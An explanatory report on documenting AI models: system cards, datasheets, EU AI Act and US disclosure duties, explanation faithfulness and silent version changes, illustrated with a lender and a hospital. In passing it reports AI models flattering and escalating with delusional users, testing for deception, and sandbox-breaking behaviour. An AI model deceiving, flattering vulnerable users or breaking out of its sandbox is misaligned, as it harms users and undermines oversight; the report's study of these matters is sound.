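# Documenting AI models: versions, vulnerabilities, explanations and what they reveal about behaviour

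## What model documentation is and what it has to answer

Model documentation is the written record of what an artificial intelligence model is, what data its developers trained it on, what they built it for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. Most of its readers did not build the model. A bank's risk officer consults it before approving a credit model, a hospital before building software on a language model, and a regulator after something has gone wrong. Since 2018 developers have settled on a few recognisable forms, which range from a page or two to over three hundred pages. Some now add explanations of why a model produced a given output.

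These readers mostly want to know how the model will behave when they use it. A document can help with that only if it describes what they will actually use, which is harder to establish for current AI products than it sounds.

### The model, the system and the snapshot

A *model* is a trained network, defined by its architecture (the arrangement of its computations) and its weights (the numbers that training adjusted). The word also covers simpler predictors, which have a few coefficients or the branches of a decision tree instead of weights. A *system* is the model plus what surrounds it in use: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), filters that block some requests or answers, tools such as web search, and routing, which decides which of several models will answer. A *snapshot* is one unchanging, identifiable version of a model. Developers save many snapshots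 during training and may swap one for another after release.

One model can behave differently inside two systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single language model, with identical weights and different safeguards. Anthropic ran the same safety tests on the final snapshot in two settings: through the API, which other software uses to call the model, with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, with a nearly final version of that service's system prompt. When testers made harmful requests in seven languages, 94.67% of responses over the API and 99.53% on claude.ai gave no help towards the harm. Wrongful refusals of innocent requests rose from none over the API to 0.34% on claude.ai. Anthropic left its production filters and monitoring out of both runs and credits the improvement to the safety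 instructions in the system prompt.

The choice of system also changes how Fable 5.1 compares with other Claude models. Over the bare API, it had the lowest share of harmless responses of the five models Anthropic listed. On claude.ai, it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best. The grading was equally strict in both settings, and many of the responses marked as failures discouraged drug use but still included procedural detail.

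Outside researchers have also found gaps between chat products and APIs, though they are less able to isolate the cause. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chat products and to the closest matching APIs. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and the rankings of the seven systems only partly matched (mean rank correlation 0.52). For the five systems with publicly circulating copies of their system prompts, adding those copies to the API calls reduced the absolute accuracy gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, but the copies may be out of date. The researchers also could not confirm that each product and API served the same model snapshot, so some of the gap may come from the model rather than the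 software and settings around it.

The gap does not always run in one direction, either. In 56 long conversations with a simulated user drifting into delusion or conspiracy, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour from ChatGPT-4o over the API as in the chat product. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chat product did worse. The study's human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held whichever grader was used. A reader therefore cannot estimate the product's behaviour by applying a standard correction to a published API score.

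A product name may cover several models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request, Anthropic uses an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Even a complete description of Fable's weights does not cover those answers.

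When two models share weights, test results for one can support some inferences about the other. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement of an earlier pair, Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in tests of Mythos 5, and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. This inference is reasonable for tendencies that training has put into the weights, but it is not a test result. The later figures for Fable 5.1 show how much a system prompt alone can change a safety measure.

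### Datasheets, cards and technical files

The oldest of the current documents is the *datasheet*, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet is a set of questions for the people who assemble a dataset, from why they made it and what it contains to who will maintain it. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill it in, because the exercise was partly meant to make the creators think, and they said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They also noted that components end up in systems whose behaviour may be far removed from the role of any one part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations to register a training dataset only if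 it has a datasheet.

Later in 2018, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, a group that again included Gebru, did the same for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed a *model card* of one to two pages, with nine sections covering, among other things, the model's version, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the test data and the results. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, so they asked for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Their worked examples were model cards for a detector of smiles in photographs and a toxic-comment detector. They listed methods for explaining a model's outputs only as optional extras.

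A *system card* is a longer report on a model or system's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, published by its developer. Meta was using the term by 2022, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, which came out of an effort to help everyday users understand services such as ranking and recommendation. The term still has no fixed meaning. The AI Research Center (TAIRC), in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, notes that one organisation may use it for the design of a whole application and another for a family of models and the decision to release them. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 covered a fast model, a reasoning model, a router between them and smaller fallback models, but its main tests applied to only some of these parts.

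System cards have grown much longer. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued in June 2026, runs to 319 pages, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is partly because a general language model has no short list of uses, unlike a smile detector, and its developer now tests it for help with weapons, for hacking and for deception as well as for accuracy. System cards are also revised after publication, so an early copy can have a different headline finding. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the card's executive summary, which had given the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour as "low" where the body of the card had "very low".

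Developers still publish short cards as well as these reports. Google now calls them "technical artifacts designed for developers" on its *Model Cards* page, whereas Mitchell and colleagues also had policymakers and affected individuals in mind. Documentation from smaller developers is uneven. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% covered architecture and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

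The public never sees the remaining document, the *confidential technical file*. A developer keeps it for regulators, or shows parts of it to customers under contract. Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act lists what the file must contain for certain systems. Developers have good reasons for secrecy, including security, privacy and trade secrets. But an outsider who finds nothing about some risk in the public card cannot tell whether the developer withheld a result or never ran the test. TAIRC's low-effort remedy is to publish what category of information is missing, why it is missing, and who may inspect it.

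### A lender and a hospital

This report uses two examples throughout. The first is a lender that trains a model on its own past loans. The data are tabular, with a row for each borrower and a column for each fact, such as income, existing debt, missed payments or years in the current job. The model estimates the probability that a new applicant will default. The lender is both the *provider* (the party that develops a model or puts it on the market) and the *deployer* (the party that uses it in its own work or product). It has the data and the model file, so it can rerun any test.

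The second is a hospital that builds a tool for drafting discharge summaries from patient notes, which the tool sends to a language model over an API. The provider is an AI company, and the hospital is only the deployer. The hospital never holds the weights and depends on the provider to disclose any change of version, but it writes its own system prompt and adds its own filters and links to patient records. The resulting system matches neither of the settings in which Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, and nobody will have measured how it behaves until the hospital runs its own tests.

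### Reading a model, and explaining one

Suppose the lender starts with a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. With invented numbers, the total for an applicant might be

*z* = −3 + 0.04 × (debt as a percentage of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in current job),

and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). An applicant with debt at 40% of income, one missed payment and five years in the job gets *z* = −1.1, a probability of about 25%. Without the missed payment *z* would be −1.9 and the probability about 13%. Nobody needs a separate explanation here. The formula is the model, and a loan officer with a calculator can see exactly what the missed payment cost.

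Suppose the lender then finds that an ensemble of several hundred decision trees predicts default better, and switches to it. People can inspect every branch of every tree, but nobody can follow how the trees combine for one applicant. This suggests that the important distinction is whether a person can follow the whole computation. Kirgis and colleagues instead separate rule-based software, which people can inspect, from machine learning, which they cannot, but the lender's logistic regression also learned its coefficients from data, and a person can follow it. Nobody can follow the whole computation of a large language model.

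For models past that point, developers use a separate method after training to explain an output. The result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. A common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Because the method is separate from the model, it can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds to the reader.

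Suppose the tree ensemble scores an applicant as a bad risk, and the explanation given is high debt. A loan officer would find this plausible, because high debt is what a loan officer would look for. But the explanation is unfaithful if the trees relied on the applicant's short stay at their current address and would have given the same score at half the debt. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. It sounds absurd that a score depended on the hour the application arrived, but that may be accurate, and if so the explanation has exposed a defect that the lender needs to fix. Asking loan officers whether explanations make sense to them measures only plausibility.

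### Which artefact, how it behaves, and why

The lender and the hospital come to their documents with the same three questions, though they look for the answers in different places.

| Question | The lender's default model | The hospital's summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which artefact does the document describe? | The exact model file and the data behind it | The provider's snapshot, plus the hospital's own prompt, filters and record links |
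| How does it behave? | Predicted against actual defaults on loans kept out of training, by group of borrower | Errors and omissions in summaries of the hospital's own notes |
| Why does it behave so? | The contribution of each input to a score | The model's written reasoning, or the provider's study of its internals |

Answering one of these questions well doesn't answer the others. The lender may be able to show that the file in production is byte for byte the file it tested, but it can't learn from that alone how often the model is wrong. Conversely, if nobody can say what produced a set of test results, the lender can't tell whether they apply to the file in production. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found its behaviour completely reversed. Either result, published alone under the endpoint's name, would have misled a reader who used the endpoint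 in the month of the other test.

Test results also don't show why a model makes its predictions. Two credit models can misjudge the same share of past applicants even though one relies on income and the other on a regional code that correlated with income in the old data. The lender would see no difference between them until it opened branches in a new region, where the code might no longer correlate with income.

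Knowing why a model produced an output is not enough to establish its error rate either. Anyone can explain exactly how the logistic regression above makes each prediction, but its coefficients may still give badly wrong predictions of who repays. The hospital has less information, since even a faithful explanation of one discharge summary covers only that summary. To learn how often the tool leaves out a drug allergy, hospital staff have to check many summaries against the records and count the omissions.

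## Deciding what to write, and for whom

A document's contents should depend on what its reader has to decide. The hospital's count of missed allergies helps the managers who decide whether to keep the tool, but it is much less useful to a patient whose own summary left out an allergy, or to an inspector who wants to know what checks the hospital ran before switching the tool on.

Accountants call information *material* if leaving it out could reasonably change a reader's decision. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) want AI companies to apply the same test to their reports. They note that benchmark scores may be useful to researchers or customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors. Their article is an opinion piece, and both have ties to Partnership on AI, which published the disclosure recommendations they discuss. The test is still a sensible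 way to decide what to include in a model's documentation.

### Five readers and their decisions

A *regulator* decides whether a system may go on sale or stay in use, and whether to investigate its provider. To make these decisions, it needs to know the system's purpose, exact version, test methods and results, known risks and history of changes, in enough detail to check the provider's claims.

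A *deployer* decides whether to use the system, for which tasks, and with what supervision. The hospital needs to know how the model performs on notes like its own, what the model tends to leave out, and when the provider will replace it, but has little use for the number of parameters.

An *auditor* has to decide whether the document is true, so a summary is not enough. The auditor also needs the test data, the logs, and access to the model to rerun the tests. Much of this is commercially sensitive, and some of it would help an attacker, so auditors usually work under confidentiality agreements.

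An *affected person*, such as an applicant the lender has refused, has to decide whether to correct an error, challenge the refusal, or change something and apply again. They need to know which facts about them counted and whether a person could have overruled the score. The model's average accuracy doesn't help them decide.

Members of the *public*, including journalists and outside researchers, decide whether to trust a product and what to demand of lawmakers. They need plain-language reports of risks and incidents that they can compare across companies.

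### What people ask for

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on these needs. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether a tool they used offered each one. Twenty of the users also took part in a focus group.

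Users, policymakers and builders all cared most about accuracy and privacy when using AI, and their average importance ratings were nearly identical, at 82 to 84 on a 100-point scale. But users reported fewer of the features as available (47%) than policymakers (60%) or builders (65%) did. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders.

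Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance and find a gap of about 35 points for users. That number is hard to interpret because importance is an average rating and availability is a percentage. Comparing the gap between groups is sounder, since importance ratings hardly varied between them. But the availability figure reflects only what respondents had noticed. Only 32% of users had heard of model cards, against 76% of builders, and 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits existed for their tool. Some of the missing information had probably been published where users never looked. Publishing more of it in the same place would not help them much, especially since users who knew of system cards rated them less useful than builders did.

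What people wanted also depended on the task. Respondents picked the three most useful features for a low-stakes question and then for a weightier one. Among users, the share choosing limits on use rose from 12% to 44% when they moved to a health question. Among builders, the share choosing at least one item such as audits or training data rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose between models instead of judging an answer. Policymakers' choices barely changed, perhaps because their scenario still had them judging a chatbot's answer rather than making a rule. These results are a reason to organise documents by the reader's decision rather than by profession. The survey wasn't designed to cover people affected by decisions that somebody else's system makes, so it provides little evidence about what a refused borrower, for example, needs.

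### What sellers write when a buyer asks

Even when it's clear what a reader needs, a seller may not supply it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives AI vendors a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about design, data, testing and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on how much they disclosed and interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten in public agencies.

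The vendors were best at saying what their products were for: 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. Vendors typically wrote that they had collected the data with "proprietary methods" or had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a metric. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can't do much with that figure without knowing what was in the test.

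The interviews suggest why. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers also wanted to read about benefits rather than technical detail. Others hoped to use the form to judge quality and risk, and both vendors and buyers saw it as a way to begin a working relationship. The coalition's own review mainly checks that the form is complete. Kuehnert and colleagues, who also volunteered with the coalition, conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. Buyers can at least use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. For example, an agency that reads "mandatory human review" can ask who reviews the system's decisions, how many they review, and how often they overturn them.

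### The file for regulators and the instructions for deployers

The FactSheet is voluntary and mostly public, and both features encourage vagueness. The European Union's AI Act instead makes disclosure of its most detailed document compulsory but confidential.

The duty applies to *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, so the lender's model qualifies. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. The hospital's tool probably falls outside both groups as long as it only drafts paperwork. If the hospital also used it to recommend treatment, medical-device law might apply, and the high-risk rules with it.

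Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write a technical file before the system goes into use and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's purpose, the provider's name and the version "reflecting its relation to previous versions". The file must also cover the system's general logic and main design choices, the training data (for which the annex uses the word "datasheets"), human oversight and cybersecurity. It must include dated and signed test reports, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and a plan for monitoring after release.

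Under Article 13, deployers receive *instructions for use*. According to RGPD's *Article 13* page, the information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions include the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it becomes risky, the input data it expects, planned changes and the human oversight it needs. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies the clauses relevant to explanation methods. One covers the system's technical ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply without a post-hoc explanation method, as long as deployers could still interpret the output and use it properly.

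These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Around the time the amendment appeared, only a handful of countries had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Once the duties apply, fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

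The amendment also lets those firms provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet produced. More important for the lender, the Act generally won't apply to a high-risk system already in use before the start date until its design changes significantly. If the lender switches from logistic regression to the tree ensemble in 2027 and then leaves it unchanged, it may not have to provide regulators with a technical file for years. A redesign in 2028 would trigger all the duties.

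### What a refused applicant can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a loan officer made the final decision.

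It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is in a part of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which the amendment postponed to December 2027. A refused applicant who relied on it today would have to argue that the right applies before the classification does. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

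Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

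The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the computation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

The lender could do this with the logistic regression from the previous section. Suppose it refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 20%. It could tell the applicant at 25% that the missed payment counted against them, and that without it the estimate would have been 13%, low enough for a loan. The lender could get the same kind of statement from the tree ensemble by rerunning it on altered data. Sending the applicant all several hundred decision trees would describe the model completely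 but wouldn't help them understand the decision.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that national law cannot decide in advance how to balance these rights.

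The ruling concerns the GDPR, not Article 86, but a court could well read the two together. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition carries over to the AI Act and asks the EU for guidelines that link explanations to enforcement and redress.

### The model underneath the system

The hospital depends on a different set of duties, in Article 53, which covers *general-purpose models*. These are models that can serve many purposes, and the language model behind the summary tool is one. The hospital is only a customer for that model, but the Act treats it as the provider of the tool, because it built the tool on the model and put it into service for its own use. Being the provider gives the hospital a claim to information from the AI company.

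The company must keep a file for regulators under Annex XI. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists the contents, starting with the model's intended tasks and going on to its architecture, parameter count, training methods, data origins, computing power and energy use. The annex requires evaluation results only for models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable ones, so the file for an ordinary general-purpose model could be complete without any test scores.

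Annex XII lists the information the company must give businesses that build on the model so that they can understand its capabilities and limits. This includes the accepted input types and sizes, the technical requirements for integration, and where the training data came from. A third document, a summary of the training content, is public. Open-source developers are exempt from the Annex XI and XII duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

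In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Model Documentation Form combines both annexes in one document and marks each field as meant for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities or downstream builders. Companies that sign the code promise to keep the form current and to keep old versions for ten years. The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a cryptographic hash or a service address. Signing gives no presumption of compliance, as stated in the Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, though a company can rely on a code the Commission has found adequate.

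The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| EU document | Who owes it to whom | Public? | Duty to update | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | System provider to authorities and outside assessors | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
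| Instructions for use (Article 13) | System provider to deployer | For most Annex III uses, through an EU database | Must stay correct and list planned changes | Same dates |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | No | None; covers one decision | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |
| Model file (Article 53, Annex XI) | Model provider to AI Office and national authorities, on request | No | Yes | 2 August 2025; two years later for models already on sale |
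| Information for builders (Article 53, Annex XII) | Model provider to system providers | Company's choice | Yes | Same dates |

This arrangement may still leave a gap for the hospital. If its tool became high-risk, the amended Article 25 would require the hospital and the AI company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the hospital needs. Otherwise, the hospital gets the Annex XII information and whatever else it can negotiate.

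### American rules

The United States has no general federal law on documenting AI models, and its rules come from individual states and industries. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish its intended uses, restrictions, languages and output types. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, much as TAIRC recommends for gaps in public cards. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

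New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Neither law gives individuals a right to an explanation.

Americans have had a right to know why they were refused credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, so the law in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A US lender could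 just cite "too many missed payments", while an EU lender would also have to explain how it used the missed payments to reach the result.

The closest rule for hospitals is in the federal programme that certifies health-record software. Since January 2025, certified products that supply a predictive decision-support tool have had to show users 31 *source attributes*, including the tool's purpose, its inputs, cautions against particular uses, how the developer checked for fairness, and measures of performance. The rule applies to software developers, so it would not cover a tool that a hospital built for itself. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing the attributes, so a hospital that wants this information should require it in its contract with the supplier.

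### From the duty to the page

Developers' current habits leave them badly prepared for the explanation duties. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 documentation requirements, mainly from 26 ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks, and looked for them in ten model cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described training or evaluation, but none had any information on explainability.

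Ten cards are a small sample. In the larger sample by Mamirov and colleagues, about a fifth of cards included something on interpretability. Leaving this information out of the ten cards was legal, since the AI Act's explanation duties fall on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but a company that builds a high-risk system on one of the models they describe would have to produce the missing information itself. Under 21 of the 26 guidelines, developers should say how a model generates explanations and for whom, but none of the guidelines covers how the quality of those explanations was tested.

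Templates can make the writing easier. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides three open-source forms for the AI Act's technical file, covering data, models and applications. Each team fills in the form for its own work and refers to the other forms instead of copying from them, and each version of a form becomes a fixed record. The lender could complete all three, but the hospital could complete only the application form and would have to refer to the AI company's documents for the rest. A form can ensure that somebody answers each question, but the answers may still be wrong. Lucaj and colleagues tried the forms on a skin-tone dataset, a model that finds human outlines in photographs and a safety system for building sites.

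A provider also has to choose an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to derive the choice from the law. They read each article for the properties it demands of an explanation, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, and combined the ratings. For Article 86 they require faithfulness, robustness (similar cases get similar explanations, and nobody can easily manipulate them) and brevity. Within each group of properties the score is

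*w* = Σ(λ × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σλ,

where λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for an optional one and 0.5 for a partial one. The final score is the average over the groups.

SHAP, a feature-attribution method, scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.8. Anchors, which explains an output with a short if-then rule, scores 1.0 for brevity but only 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.33 for robustness, an average of 0.68. Its robustness score is low because it can give different rules on different runs.

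It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Sovrano and colleagues started from ratings that ChatGPT had proposed, though they later changed every one, and they warn that a score does not prove compliance. Their formula also gives brevity as much weight as faithfulness, a weighting that does not come from the law. DiCE, a method that looks for small changes in the input that would reverse a decision, gets 0.67 by the same formula, well below SHAP. Yet its output is close to what the Court of Justice suggested might satisfy the GDPR. Article 86 also calls for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, including whether a loan officer could overrule it, which no method that looks only at the model can provide.

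The table below lists the main contents for both examples, using invented details. The lender's entries follow Annex IV and Articles 13 and 86. The hospital has no equivalent legal duty as long as its tool stays outside the high-risk group, but its doctors and managers need the same facts.

| Required content | Lender's default model | Hospital's summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Estimates default risk on personal loans up to €20,000; not for mortgages or business loans | Drafts discharge summaries for a doctor to check and sign; not for choosing treatment |
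| Version | Model 3.1, a tree ensemble; replaced logistic regression 3.0 in March | Provider's snapshot name, with the hospital's prompt version 12 and filter version 4 |
| Data | 180,000 of the lender's own loans from 2016 to 2023; few borrowers under 21 | Provider's Annex XII description; the hospital supplied no notes for training |
| Test results | Predicted and actual defaults on 40,000 loans kept out of training, by age and region | 400 summaries checked against patient records; nine left out an allergy |
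| Known limits | Overestimates risk for people with under a year of credit history | Leaves out more when the notes run past 20 pages |
| Human oversight | A loan officer reviews each refusal and can overturn it | A doctor checks allergies and medicines against the record before signing |
| Explanation | Main reasons for the refusal, one change that would have reversed it, and the officer's part in the decision | A link from each statement to the note that supports it; no claim about the model's internal reasoning |
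| Updates | New entry and full retest after any retraining | Contract requires 30 days' notice of a new snapshot; staff then repeat the 400-summary check |

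## Tying the document to the version in use

The contract entitles the hospital to 30 days' notice of a new snapshot, but the hospital's document can still go out of date without anyone noticing. The provider may release a new snapshot under the old name without giving notice, or keep the same snapshot and change another part of the system.

### What can change after release

Developers often keep training a model after releasing it. When DeepSeek moved its V4-Flash model from the preview to version 0731, it kept the architecture and size and redid only the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. A document that described V4-Flash by its architecture and parameter count would still have been accurate, even though the weights had changed. DeepSeek switched to the new version in its API but not in its app or on its website.

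A company can also store the same weights with fewer bits per number, which is called *quantisation*. This makes a model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Customers of *inference hosts*, companies that run other developers' models, often can't tell how heavily a host has quantised a model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Together AI served OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose.

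The parts of a system around the model's weights change too. Altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, three times in 2025, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Microsoft's Azure service has default content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model may refuse different requests on the two services. Providers can also change the tools, the routing, the documents a model searches, or how much computation it may use for an answer.

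Any of these changes can happen without a change of name. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a *silent update* if it materially alters what users see and the provider does not disclose it for a specific version and date. An unannounced change to a filter therefore counts even if the weights stay the same, but a complete retraining doesn't if the provider documents it.

### Dates, aliases and hashes

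A *dated identifier*, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, should refer to the same snapshot for as long as it works. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. Software that calls an alias gets each improvement and each new fault without anyone editing the code.

Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases behind DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months, starting in May 2024. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, so a careful customer could track the changes, but a test result published under "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of the ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at V4-Flash and scheduled the alias for withdrawal that July. DeepSeek still uses undated names, and the November 2026 entry in its *Change Log* refers to a model simply as deepseek-flash. Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models* lists an October update of V4.1-Flash under its own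 numbered identifier beside the original, so customers can choose between them.

Some identifiers without a date still refer to a fixed model. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the Claude 4.6 generation, but according to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier refers to the same model for as long as the identifier exists. The guarantee excludes convenience aliases for some earlier models, which Anthropic moved to the most recent snapshot. Customers can look up the identifier behind an alias with the API call described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. A hospital that used an alias could do this every morning and log the result.

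Even a fixed identifier is only a label that the provider applies. A *content hash* is computed from the file itself. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. The lender can hash its model file after testing and again in production, and if the strings match, the files are the same. Among the companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only the host Replicate identified deployments this way. It also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can return to the exact one they tested. A remote customer still relies on Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies.

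### What outsiders can check

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study covers seven hosts and nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It scores the nine companies on 29 questions, such as whether a customer can pin a version, how much notice the company gives before retiring one, and whether its safety reports identify the version it tested. Yes-or-no questions are worth one point and numerical ones up to three, for a maximum of 37. It assesses the hosts on four separate questions.

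The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI got the most (23) and Meta the fewest (8), though access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, which limited what the scorer could verify. Six of the hosts got three points out of four, and Fireworks AI got two. Some of the individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
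|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind aliases | 2 |
| A safety report that identifies the tested snapshot | 1, partially |
| A way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

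Most of these companies evidently test their models and publish results, but they don't provide a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from the model they tested to the model they serve.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated snapshot produced which scores. Developers who use the API call snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so an auditor who measured a different refusal rate over the API couldn't tell whether the published figure was wrong or belonged to another version. The auditor also couldn't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied during the tests, because those policies cover the whole service.

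Anthropic is the partial exception. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but the scores may not be those of the released model. Developers also run some analyses of a model's internals on earlier snapshots.

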